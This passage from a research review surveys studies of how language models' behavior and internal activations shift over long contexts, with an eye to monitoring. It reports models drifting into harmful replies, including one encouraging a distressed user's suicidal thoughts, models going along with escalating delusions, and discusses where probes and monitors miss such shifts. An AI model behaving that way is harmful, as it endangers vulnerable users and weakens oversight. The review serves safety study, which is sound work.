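Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight, which fits the second and third rows but not the last two. If a model in effect remembers only two or three flips, its estimate will jump with each new one. Averaging its estimates over many runs with the same coin cancels out the jumps and leaves a smooth, roughly correct curve. The researchers also say that instruction tuning generally shortens the memory, but of the three models they list both with and without it, tuning shortened the memory in two and lengthened it in Mistral 7B.

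*BayesBench* (2026) found different departures from Bayesian updating in other models, which it gave 100 coin flips, one per turn. Smaller models often kept their predictions too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently moved theirs toward 0% or 100%, even for coins that landed heads a quarter or three-quarters of the time. These results suggest that scale makes models more responsive to the flips but not better calibrated.

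Training can bring a model closer to Bayesian behavior. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied a task in which a model recommends one of three flights, is told which one the user preferred, and tries again, for five rounds. They compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B. The first had no training on the task. The second was trained on the users' true choices, and the third on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including the mistaken ones it made while still uncertain.

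The untrained version agreed with the Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, as expected by chance. Training on true choices raised agreement to 69%, and training on the assistant's recommendations raised it to 84%. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained version, as Bayes' rule requires when order is irrelevant. The mistakes of the version trained on recommendations were also more sensible. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last.

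These results show that a model can learn near-Bayesian updating but can also lack it on an ordinary-looking task, so it would be risky to assume, without checking, that a model updates this way in a new setting. Even the best version disagreed with the assistant in about one case out of six, and five rounds are too few to reveal much about the shape of a transition.

### Bayesian on average

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) defend the Bayesian account in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* by accepting the failed tests and changing what the theory has to explain. A transformer's predictions depend on the order of its examples even when the order is meaningless, whereas a Bayesian would make the same prediction for every order. Chlon and colleagues prove that the model's expected error for one order, measured against the Bayesian prediction, equals the error that remains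 after averaging the model's predictions over all the orders, plus a penalty for using only one.

Error here is the extra log loss per prediction, in bits. With 256 coin flips in the context, Qwen2.5-7B had an error of 0.020 bits for a single ordering of the flips, equivalent to predicting 58% when the Bayesian answer is 50%. Averaging the predictions over orderings reduced the error to about 0.002 bits, equivalent to predicting 53%. The two figures come from slightly different calculations, but they suggest that order accounts for most of the discrepancy. With only a few examples, the averaged predictions were also closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequency of heads.

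Experiments support this account. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers without positional encoding, the signal that tells a network where each token is, and the order effect vanished. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position count within each example cut the variation between orders by a factor of about 21. Order had little practical effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Of 359 questions that the averaged predictions got wrong, 319 were wrong in every order tested.

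This is a reasonable reply to Falck and colleagues. A model can fail an exact test and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian, and Chlon and colleagues concede that their models aren't exact Bayesian learners. The problem arises when someone wants to forecast a particular conversation. A conversation happens once, in one order, and the order usually matters to its meaning, so there is no set of equivalent orders to average over.

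A small average error can also hide a large error about rare behaviors. Suppose the Bayesian theory gives a harmful response a probability of one in a million, while the model's true probability is one in a thousand. The difference amounts to only 0.0014 bits, less than the averaged error for coin flips. A theory could therefore predict ordinary text extremely well and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand about the behavior a monitor is meant to detect.

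Order effects would also make the transition point harder to predict. Take the earlier example in which the log-odds are b plus the square root of the number of shots, and suppose the order of the shots moves the log-odds up or down by up to 1. With b = −6, the transition would fall anywhere from 25 to 49 shots instead of at 36. With b = −20, it would fall between 361 and 441 instead of at 400, a range that is wider in shots but narrower relative to the number of shots needed. A forecast for one conversation therefore needs a range as well as a central estimate. To find that range, experimenters would have to present the same shots in several orders and record where each run switches.

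## How internal representations move as context accumulates

Access to a model's activations as well as its output might make it easier to forecast when its behavior will change during a conversation. That depends on whether the activations reach a readable intermediate state before the behavior changes, or change only at the same time or afterward. Experiments have found examples of all three.

### A factuality direction that reverses

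In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a probe for factual accuracy in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They asked yes-or-no questions, filled in "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer, and recorded the activations at that word. They trained the probe on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and it learned a direction in the activations that separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

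When the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it just two reversed answers, its accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%, and the readings from the first version of the probe reversed too. The probe may have learned which answer the conversation called for rather than which answer was true, so the researchers retrained it with opposite-day examples included. The retrained probe had to identify the true answer in both settings.

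They summarized its readings with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(correct answer) − φ(incorrect answer)]

Here φ is the probe's log-odds that an answer is factual, and the sum runs over all the questions. If the probe gives +3 to the correct answer and −2 to the incorrect one, that question adds 5 to the sum. If the scores later become −1 and +2, it subtracts 3. A negative total means the probe now scores the incorrect answers as more factual than the correct ones, on average.

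The main tests used two conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Within a few exchanges, the margin turned negative for questions on the conversation's topic but changed little for general facts. The model's answers followed the same pattern.

| Questions | No conversation | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
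|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

Gemma had written neither conversation; the researchers replayed the text as if it had. The reversal was similar when they repeated only the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies. Fiction had much less effect than the conversations. A story about a civilization inside the sun barely moved the margin, and one about a conscious language model named Gemma moved it somewhat more.

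In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence of role-play rather than a lasting change in what the model knows. A reading that follows the current speaker this closely is unlikely to reveal a slow build-up toward a later change. Other directions track the role itself, such as the Assistant Axis, which measures how close a model is to its default persona.

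The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. The cause could be size itself or the smallest model's poorer handling of long contexts. So larger models are not necessarily easier to read with a fixed probe.

These results don't establish whether the activations or the answers changed first, because the researchers tracked the margin exchange by exchange but reported accuracy only for whole conversations. A margin near zero partway through a conversation is also ambiguous. It might be near zero on every question, or the probe might have reversed on half of them, just as an average over runs can hide individual jumps.

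A drop in an internal score doesn't always signal a coming change in behavior. When the researchers added an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticizes its own earlier replies, the margin for chakra questions partly recovered but stayed negative. The margin for general facts unexpectedly fell, but accuracy on those facts remained at about 95%.

The reversal is correlational. The probe reads activations after the answer is already in the text, so Lampinen and colleagues could not directly test whether those activations influence the answer. They did push activations along a related direction at the token just before the answer. This made "yes" more likely when there was no conversation or after the consciousness conversation, but less likely after the chakra conversation.

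### From one distribution to another

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, 1,000 numbers drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. They then switched to a bell curve with a mean of 700 and the same standard deviation, so the change began at a known point. Each number from 0 to 999 is a single token for this model, so its output probabilities directly give a distribution for the next number.

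The mean of that distribution quickly settled near 700. Its spread widened after the switch and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The activations moved similarly, from the region associated with the first distribution, through a phase of high uncertainty, to the region associated with the second.

A single process could explain why the spread recovers more slowly than the mean. Suppose the model's output is a blend of the two bell curves. When the old curve's weight has fallen to 5%, the mean is 680, which is 95% of the way from 300 to 700, but the standard deviation is still 133 instead of 100. Early in the transition, when the new curve's weight first reaches 5%, the mean has moved only from 300 to 320, while the standard deviation has already risen to 133. In this example, the spread is a more sensitive sign of a transition than the mean, both at the start and at the end.

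This intermediate state also appears in the output probabilities, so detecting it doesn't require a probe. It was also brief. The model had fully adapted by the time it had seen 300 numbers from the new distribution. At that point, an observer who assumed that all the numbers came from one unchanging source would still expect a mean of about 392. The model's speed is consistent with the forgetting that Gupta and colleagues found in coin-flip experiments. When Sarfati and colleagues alternated the two distributions in ten blocks of 1,000 numbers, later transitions were faster and took a more direct path, so a model that has switched before may show less of an intermediate phase.

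The path through the activations was curved, so probes trained to distinguish two neighboring means lost accuracy on means farther away. A probe trained only on the start and end of a transition might therefore be inaccurate in the middle.

Sarfati and colleagues also intervened by moving activations halfway along the straight line between the two regions. This produced a predicted distribution with a mean of about 500 but far too wide a spread. Moving them along the curve instead kept the spread close to 100. These interventions are good evidence that the activations control the predicted distribution, at least in a small model working with numbers.

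### Smooth stories and switching regimes

Ordinary text can also produce smooth internal change. *Stories in Space* stopped Llama-3.1-8B after each sentence of a short story and asked it to rate the story for happiness, sadness and other emotions. In one story, happiness fell when a boy dropped into a hole, sadness rose when he found frightened creatures trapped there, and both reversed when he rescued them. Each curve came from a single story, so averaging over stories can't explain the smoothness.

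A probe could predict these ratings from activations recorded before the model saw any question about emotion, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe and the ratings described the same point in the story, not what came next, so the probe gave no early warning of a change. The ratings also varied by degree, and a model might change more suddenly when it has to choose between two distinct personas.

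The researchers tested the directions by steering the model's activations along them. Steering along a probe's direction at one layer had almost no effect on the ratings, because later layers cancelled the change. Steering at seven layers together did shift the ratings. So did steering along a direction built from differences in average activations, even at a single layer. These results are causal evidence that the model uses these representations, although the direction that best reads a concept is not always the most effective one for changing it.

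In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) propose that internal representations move less continuously. They recorded activations after each sentence of written reasoning from eight language models and fitted a statistical model with several "regimes". Within a regime, the next internal state is a linear function of the current one, plus noise. At each sentence, the regime has some chance of switching. With four regimes, the statistical model explained 68% of the variance in new data, compared with 51% for a single linear rule.

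In a case study on misinformation, Carson and Reisizadeh inserted misleading prompts into chains of about 50 reasoning steps by Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B, and tracked the probability that the model would call a false claim true. In most chains, this probability stayed near 0 or moved sharply toward 1. In some, it changed little at first and then shifted abruptly. A version of their statistical model with three regimes (factual, transitional and misinformed) predicted the final outcome with 88% accuracy for Llama and 85% for Gemma, clearly better than simpler methods.

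There is only limited evidence that the transitional regime is the intermediate state a monitor would need. The researchers describe it as covering probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and any chain that crosses from one end of the probability scale to the other in several steps will have points in that range. The accuracy figures also don't show how many steps in advance the shift could be predicted.

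The fitted model offers little warning of the first switch, because a chain's chance of leaving a regime depends only on which regime it is in, not on how long it has been there or where its activations lie within it. Any lead time would come from the transitional regime. If a chain had a 25% chance of leaving that regime at each sentence, it would spend four sentences there on average, but a quarter of chains would leave after just one. The misleading prompts changed the models' answers, but Carson and Reisizadeh did not alter any activations, so the regimes describe the data but have not been shown to cause the change.

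### A threshold between three and five demonstrations

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) report the reverse pattern, in which an internal measure jumps while behavior improves gradually. They used simple tasks such as capitalizing or repeating a word. They recorded Llama-3.2-3B's activations on demonstrations of one task and inserted them into a prompt demonstrating another. They counted the first task as transferred if the model then performed it.

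| Demonstrations | Ordinary accuracy | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 0% |
| 2 | 85% | 0% |
| 3 | 94% | 0% |
| 5 | 98% | 93% |

Cheng and Zhang conclude that the internal representation of a task needs a minimum number of demonstrations, but they did not test four demonstrations. The 93% transfer figure also comes from favorable pairs of tasks. Across all 56 pairs, transfer averaged only about 17%, and it worked mainly when the two tasks had similar output formats.

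This was an intervention, but the threshold may come from the method. The receiving prompt always contained five demonstrations, so activations from three could probably replace only about three-fifths of it, and the remaining two demonstrations would still support the original task. In a separate test with full sets of activations, replacing 10 of about 19 output tokens produced only 10% transfer, while replacing all of them produced 90%. The jump could therefore reflect how much of the old evidence an experimenter must remove rather than how suddenly the new representation forms. Matching the number of demonstrations in the two prompts would help separate these explanations.

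Even if the threshold is real, it would be useless as an early sign, because the model already performed the tasks with 94% accuracy before any transfer was possible.

A second result, more relevant to monitoring, is that a probe can identify a task perfectly from activations the model doesn't need. A probe at the last token of the demonstrations identified the task with 100% accuracy, but replacing the activations there did not transfer the task at any of the 28 layers, and erasing them at a middle layer left the model's accuracy at 100%. By contrast, adding noise to the activations at the start of the final question disrupted 53–100% of correct answers when done in the first half of the network.

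### Which moves first

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the clearest case of an internal change preceding a behavioral one. They placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on a grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a random walk between neighboring words. The model had to predict a valid next word. They measured the internal change by calculating an "energy", the sum of the squared distances between the activations of connected words. The energy falls as the activations come to resemble the grid.

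The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise rapidly. Accuracy here was the total probability the model gave to valid next words, so a pass/fail cut-off can't explain the delay. But accuracy had already been rising slowly, and someone watching the output probabilities would have seen some change too. A monitor would also need to know which new structure to look for, because calculating the energy requires knowing the grid in advance.

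The new structure didn't have to replace the old one. When the researchers arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the usual order still dominated the activations and the scrambled order appeared in less prominent dimensions, yet the model learned to follow the scrambled ring. The evidence that these representations influence the model's predictions is preliminary. Altering the activations along the grid's two main dimensions affected the model's ability to predict valid words.

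In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order, with behavior changing before the internal representation had fully shifted. They had two copies of a model argue over a subjective choice for ten rounds, each stating its decision every round, and trained a probe to detect agreement. After one copy switched to the other's decision, its activations still differed from those of models that had agreed from the start. This gap narrowed over the next three rounds.

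Part of this lag may come from comparing a binary choice with a continuous reading. If the reading moves steadily from disagreement to agreement, the choice will flip somewhere in the middle and the reading will keep moving afterward. The context also still contains the model's arguments for its old position, which could affect the activations without making a return to it more likely.

The probe's readings were too noisy within individual conversations to be much use as a warning. On average, they changed direction in more than half of the rounds, far more often than the stated decisions did. A clear trend appeared only when Simhi and colleagues averaged the readings across many conversations.

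| Source | Internal change | Timing relative to behavior | Intervention on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues | Factuality direction reverses | Unknown | Yes, on a related direction |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Uncertainty rises, then falls | Together | Yes |
| *Stories in Space* | Smooth movement between emotions | Together | Yes |
| Carson and Reisizadeh | Transitional regime | Unknown | No |
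| Cheng and Zhang | Task becomes transferable | Behavior first | Yes |
| Park, Lee and colleagues | Activations form a map of the grid | Activations slightly first | Preliminary |
| Simhi and colleagues | Agreement reading rises | Activations finish later | No |

Intermediate internal states exist, but only the grid experiment found one that was complete before the main change in behavior, and then only slightly before. None of these experiments shows that a probe can reliably predict a behavioral shift in a single natural conversation while the output probabilities are still flat.

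A general-purpose warning signal may be hard to find in activations. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found groups of activation patterns that were more common when an agent changed its preferred action during reasoning. The same groups appeared whether the agent switched from a good action to a bad one or the reverse, so they could be used to detect a changing decision but not to tell whether the change was harmful. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), edits to a conversation's history that altered Qwen3-14B's later behavior also tended to cause larger changes in its activations. But no single probe identified those edits consistently across tasks, and restoring the original activations gave evidence of a causal link on only one task.

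## Long conversations: slow drift, levelling off and sudden turns

A conversation gives a model more mixed evidence about how to respond than a many-shot prompt does. A user may spend ten messages on a conspiracy theory and then ask for a recipe, as they might ask any ordinary assistant. The user also reacts to the model's replies, perhaps pressing harder after a sympathetic answer or changing the subject after a refusal. Those replies then become evidence about what the next one should be like.

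### How a model's own replies feed back

An ordinary reply makes another ordinary reply more likely, and a reply in the new style makes another of that style more likely. A small extension of the Bayesian account shows where this can lead. Let E be the evidence for the new behavior that has built up so far, so that the log-odds of the behavior are b + E, and let p be the matching probability. After each exchange,

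new E = rE + u + w(2p − 1)

Here r is the fraction of earlier evidence that still counts, u is the evidence in the user's message, and w is the weight of the model's own reply. The factor 2p − 1 averages over the replies the model might give. It is close to −1 while the model nearly always behaves the old way, and close to +1 once it nearly always behaves the new way. The table uses invented values with b = −3, which gives a starting probability of 4.7%.

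| Memory (r) | User (u) | Own reply (w) | Probability of the new behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Rises to 9% and stays there |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Passes 10% at turn 7, 50% at turn 18 and 90% at turn 24 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Settles at 2% or 98%, depending on where it starts |

In the first row, the model loses a fifth of the evidence at every turn, so the loss soon equals the gain and the evidence levels off. The second row has the same user but no such loss, and the shift accelerates. At first the model's ordinary replies cancel most of the user's influence, so the evidence grows by only 0.12 per turn. Once the new behavior dominates, the replies add to the evidence and the growth approaches 0.5 per turn. The second half of the change is therefore faster than the first, the reverse of a many-shot curve with diminishing returns. With a gentler user (u = 0.1), the shift would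 never start, because the ordinary replies would outweigh the user's messages and make the new behavior even rarer.

The third row has two stable states because the model's own replies carry so much weight. A conversation that starts at 5% falls to 2%, while one that a forceful message has pushed above 50% rises to 98%. A small change in input can also cause a jump. If the user's pressure, u, increases gradually, the low state lasts until u reaches about 0.81, when the probability is still only 15%. Slightly more pressure then raises it to 99%. Easing off slightly would not reverse the change, because the low state returns only when u falls below 0.39.

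Conversations with real people offer some evidence of feedback. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, analyzed 207,443 chatbot replies in a Stanford collection of chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The strongest predictor of an undesirable reply was the share of earlier content that was undesirable, with an odds ratio of 4.7 (the factor by which the odds rise with the predictor). An undesirable user message just before the reply had an odds ratio of 2.7. Conversation length made no detectable difference.

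The pattern fits a model whose earlier replies influence its later ones, but it would also appear if some conversations stayed on a dangerous subject. Many messages are better evidence of such a subject than one, so the share of earlier content that was undesirable would predict the next reply even if the model's own replies had no influence. Johnson and Huo partly addressed this by shuffling the replies within each conversation. Undesirable replies were next to each other more often in the real order than in the shuffled ones. Differences between whole conversations therefore can't be the only cause, but a dangerous subject that comes up for a while and then passes could still explain the result.

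### Stated beliefs move first

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views before and after giving them something to discuss or read. They also set tasks in which the model's choice of tool implied a view, much as booking a vegan restaurant implies a view about eating meat.

After debating moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated answers and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9%. GPT-5 changed 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with factual information. The researchers also varied the length of the persuasion from 2 to 10 rounds for these two models. The stated answers changed early and then levelled off, but the choices of action kept shifting as the conversation went on, so someone who monitored only the stated answers would have concluded too soon that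 the change was over.

Each stated answer was a choice between two positions, so this curve shows how many answers had flipped. As with averages over single runs, each answer may have flipped all at once.

Reading books and other long texts had smaller effects. Grok 4 changed the most, switching 27.2% of its stated answers to political questions. With conservative texts, the shift generally grew as the reading increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, while with progressive texts it came early or not at all. The models' initial answers leaned progressive, which left less room to move in that direction, so this difference may reflect the models' starting point more than the texts.

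Geng and colleagues masked the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each political topic, and Grok 4 still shifted on 90% of the questions they tested with conservative texts. The shift therefore did not seem to depend on a few key sentences. The model may have been responding to the text's overall outlook, which would fit the idea that it infers a hidden concept. The masking may also have missed relevant arguments that used different vocabulary.

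### A level that may be mostly noise

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) make the clearest claim that drift levels off. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's output probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for staying on task. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. In one task, a model repeatedly rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a more conversational tone, then a personal anecdote, and so on. In another, models played customers shopping or booking flights.

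The divergence fluctuated over 8 to 10 turns but did not keep growing. To explain this, the researchers proposed that a large divergence tends to shrink and a small one to grow. They fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

change in D = a + sD + noise

D is the current divergence, and a negative slope s means that D tends to return to −a/s. For Llama-3.1-70B, a was 15.5 and s was −1.05, so this level was 14.8. Reminding the models of their goal lowered the level in most settings.

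A slope near −1 is weak evidence of a force that pulls the model back. If D were an independent random number with a mean of 15 at every turn, a value of 20 would be followed, on average, by a fall of 5, and a value of 10 by a rise of 5. The slope would be exactly −1, and the fitted line would explain half of the variance in the changes, close to the 49% found for Llama-3.1-70B.

One of the other fits contradicts the theory. When the smaller Llama-3.1-8B received reminders, its slope was −2.44. Taken literally, each departure from the stable level would be followed by one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, so the model would swing ever more widely. The likely reason is too little data, since eight turns provide only seven changes to fit.

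The measure also doesn't track how far a model moves from its starting point. Llama and GPT-4.1 write differently from the first turn, which may account for much of a steady divergence of 15. The experiments do support the claim that conflicting instructions did not make these models diverge increasingly within about ten turns.

### Topic, length and the assistant persona

Models drift from their default persona much more on some topics than on others. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, identified a direction in the activations that separates a model's default assistant persona from 275 other roles, such as a ghost or a bard. They followed three open models through conversations of up to 15 turns, with a stronger model playing the user. In coding and writing help, the activations stayed within the normal range for the assistant. In therapy-like conversations and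 philosophical conversations about AI, they drifted a long way toward the other roles. All three models showed this pattern with each of three simulated users.

The average curves drift slowly, but the cause may be a gradual change in what the user writes. Lu and colleagues could predict much of the next reply's position on the axis from the user's latest message alone, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.53 to 0.77. The same message barely predicted the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). A request for a checklist tended to bring an assistant-like reply, and a demand to describe what existence feels like tended to bring a different kind, largely regardless of the model's earlier position. That leaves less of the drift to be explained by momentum from earlier turns, although the user's message itself depends on the conversation that led to it.

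Departing from the assistant persona isn't harmful in itself. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but playing the demon led to more harmful answers. Across many roles, the correlation between a model's position on the axis and its rate of harmful answers on the next turn was 0.39 to 0.52. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B drifted steadily while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Limiting the model's activations mitigated this.

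Fifteen turns is short compared with professional use. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, some with more than 2,000 user messages. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was, and then discarded it so that the question couldn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant manner. Claude would typically disclaim any preference after the filler, but might choose Python after a long coding session.

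On one session with 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than with filler. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell by 0.83 points, while Claude Opus 4.1's barely changed. Across all 57 sessions, the shift was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. Summarizing the earlier context to free up space, which coding tools do automatically, made little difference.

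The models that shifted did so early in the session, rather than gradually throughout it or at a late threshold. A tenth of a session can be more than 200 user messages, so the researchers also sampled the start of one session more densely. Some models shifted almost at once, others after tens of agent steps, and one hardly at all. Scrambled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect to the real history, so the models seem to respond to the presence of real work in the context rather than to a particular sequence of events.

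The size of the shift is much less certain than its timing. The main judge put the average across the 57 sessions at 0.165 points, but judges from other model families disagreed even about its direction. The size also varies widely between models. In tests of newer models in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing.

Lu and colleagues found little drift in coding, which doesn't necessarily conflict with Ding and colleagues' result. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while a model answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask about something else. A model might remain a conventional assistant while it fixes a bug and still answer a personal question less guardedly afterward.

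### When two models talk to each other

When models talk to each other, no user supplies new evidence, so feedback plays a larger part. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply to a vector that represents its meaning and style, then subtracted the topic's average vector.

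When both debaters were copies of one model, conversations from different models started in a shared region and gradually moved into separate regions, one for each model. The distance from each model's region to the nearest other region was greater than the spread of its own. Repeated runs ended in similar places, and so did conversations in which neither copy had a side to defend. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like, by analogy with the states a physical system returns to. The case for this analogy would be stronger if conversations pushed out of a region came back to it.

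Pairing different models usually brought their endpoints closer together, by 24% on average. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way toward its partner's usual region, while Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter of the way. Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. Some of the models' opinions softened toward neutrality and some reversed, while Grok 4.1 held an extreme position throughout.

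Ko and Geiping recount a more dramatic example. Anthropic found in 2025 that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with almost no words. One proposed explanation is that each copy responded with slightly more enthusiasm than the other had shown. This would be a runaway like the one in the feedback example, but the cause remains uncertain.

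### Fifteen models and the same thirty messages

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) has the most varied set of curves. The researchers sent the same 30 messages, one for each simulated day, to 15 models. The fictional user begins with stress and worries about online privacy, comes to suspect that algorithms control his friends, and ends by asking the AI to be his ally against them. The messages did not adapt to the replies, so any difference between the curves came from the models.

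Four raters scored each reply from 1, for taking the user's claims at face value, to 4, for consistently treating them as signs of a mental health problem. The shift they measured was therefore a desirable one, toward recognizing the danger. The researchers fitted an S-curve to the scores:

score = 1 + (L − 1)/(1 + e^(−k(t − t50)))

L is the final score, t50 is the day the curve is halfway to L, and k sets the steepness. The fourth column below shows the time the curve takes to go from 10% to 90% of its full rise, which is 4.4/k days.

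| Model | Midpoint (day) | k | Days from 10% to 90% | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.22 | 3.6 | 0.996 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7.6 | 0.15 | 29 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.8 | 0.18 | 24 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20.9 | 10.4 | 0.4 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 21.7 | 0.92 | 4.8 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 0.40 | 11 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 24.9 | – | – | 0.07 |

The two GPT-5.1 models changed so slowly that their fitted transitions take up most of the month. Claude Opus 4.1 switched between one message and the next. Claude Opus 3 moved back and forth between taking the claims at face value and questioning them, so an S-curve explains only 7% of the variance in its scores. DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash never recognized the problem, but they still changed over the month, giving fewer factual explanations and more emotional support.

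The table covers only one conversation per model, so it can't show how much of this variety would recur if the conversations were repeated. The four-point scale is also coarse, which makes some gradual changes look like steps, and the midpoint for GPT-5.1 Thinking could be anywhere from day 2 to day 23 depending on which raters' scores are used.

The sudden switch in Claude Opus 4.1 may also have been an ordinary response to a different kind of message. For the first 20 days, the user talks about devices, news feeds and other people. On day 21 he asks whether the AI is different from other algorithms, "maybe more aware or independent". Opus 4.1 switched that day, and five other models first raised mental health concerns between days 22 and 26, as the user's claims about the AI grew stranger. A model can correct a false claim about itself with more confidence than a vague suspicion about advertising.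 A gradual change may still have come before the switch, because the models that switched late had begun to interpret the user's state of mind in the preceding days.

### The tipping formula

A jump could also occur without a new message from the user, because the model's own output keeps changing the context. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, derived a formula for when this happens in a single attention head, one of the many units a model uses to weigh the parts of its context.

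The simplified head has two possible outputs, good and bad, with vectors G and B. The prompt has a vector P. The head forms a weighted average of everything in the context and chooses the output with the larger dot product with that average. (A dot product, written P·G, is larger when two vectors are longer or point in more similar directions.) Each item's weight grows exponentially with its dot product with the latest output. After n good outputs, the lead of good over bad is therefore proportional to

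e^(P·G) × P·(G − B) − n × e^(G·G) × G·(B − G)

The output tips when this reaches zero, which happens at

n* = e^((P − G)·G) × P·(G − B) / [G·(B − G)]

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P·(G − B) | How strongly the prompt favors good output over bad |
| G·(B − G) | How much each good output pulls the average toward bad output |
| e^((P − G)·G) | How much attention the prompt receives relative to each good output |

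If the prompt already contains some good tokens, their number is subtracted from the total. If the prompt favors bad output, the model starts badly and n* is zero. If it favors good output and G·(B − G) is negative, good output sustains itself and no tipping occurs. Delayed tipping requires the prompt to favor good output while G·B exceeds G·G. By this measure, good output then resembles bad output more than it resembles itself, which can happen when B is a longer vector than G.

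If P·G = 1, P·B = 0.5, G·G = 1 and G·B = 1.05, the prompt gives good output a lead of 0.5, and each good output reduces that lead by 0.05, so the tipping point is 10 good outputs. With G·B = 1.02, the tipping point moves to 25, and with G·B = 1 there is none. A forecast of the tipping point is therefore very sensitive to small errors in G·B.

In this example, everything inside the head changes gradually. The jump occurs because the head always produces the most probable output, so a small change can completely reverse the result when two outputs are nearly tied. If software instead sampled outputs according to their probabilities, the chance of a good output would fall only from 62% to 50% over the first ten outputs. Longer vectors would make that fall steeper, but it would still be smooth.

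The 2025 paper checked the formula only against a numerical simulation of the same head, which confirms the algebra but not that the formula applies to real models. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) treated a whole network as one effective head, replaced single tokens with classes of sentences, and added up the contribution of every earlier item in the conversation. In this version, new content that resembles bad output brings the tipping point closer, and content that points away from bad output delays it.

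They tested six small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 million to 410 million parameters, on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" In 15 of 16 clear cases, the formula correctly predicted whether bad output would come immediately or after a delay. Over all 18 cases it was right 16 times, only three more than a rule that always predicted immediate tipping would have been. In a later test by Johnson and Huo that added Pythia-12B, with 12 billion parameters, the formula was right in 19 of 21 cases.

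None of these seven models had been trained as a chat assistant. The tests also covered single answers to single questions, and mostly measured whether tipping was immediate, not how many turns it would take. For commercial chatbots, the papers rely on qualitative similarities with reports of harmful conversations. The formula shows that an abrupt change under steady input is possible, but it can't yet be used to forecast one in a modern assistant.

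Delayed tipping also works differently from the feedback described at the start of this section, in which ordinary replies help keep the behavior ordinary. In delayed tipping, good output gradually reduces its own advantage over bad output, and only bad output reinforces itself. The Stanford logs are consistent with bad output reinforcing itself, since undesirable replies tended to follow one another. They don't clearly support the gradual weakening of good output, which might be expected to make long conversations riskier.

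### Abrupt prompts and the conversations that survive them

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, used a medical research method for studying how long patients live after treatment. They asked nine models questions from 39 academic subjects and kept the conversations that began with a correct answer. In each one, they then made up to eight attempts to change the model's answer, such as an appeal to expert opinion or a rude dismissal, and counted the first wrong answer as failure.

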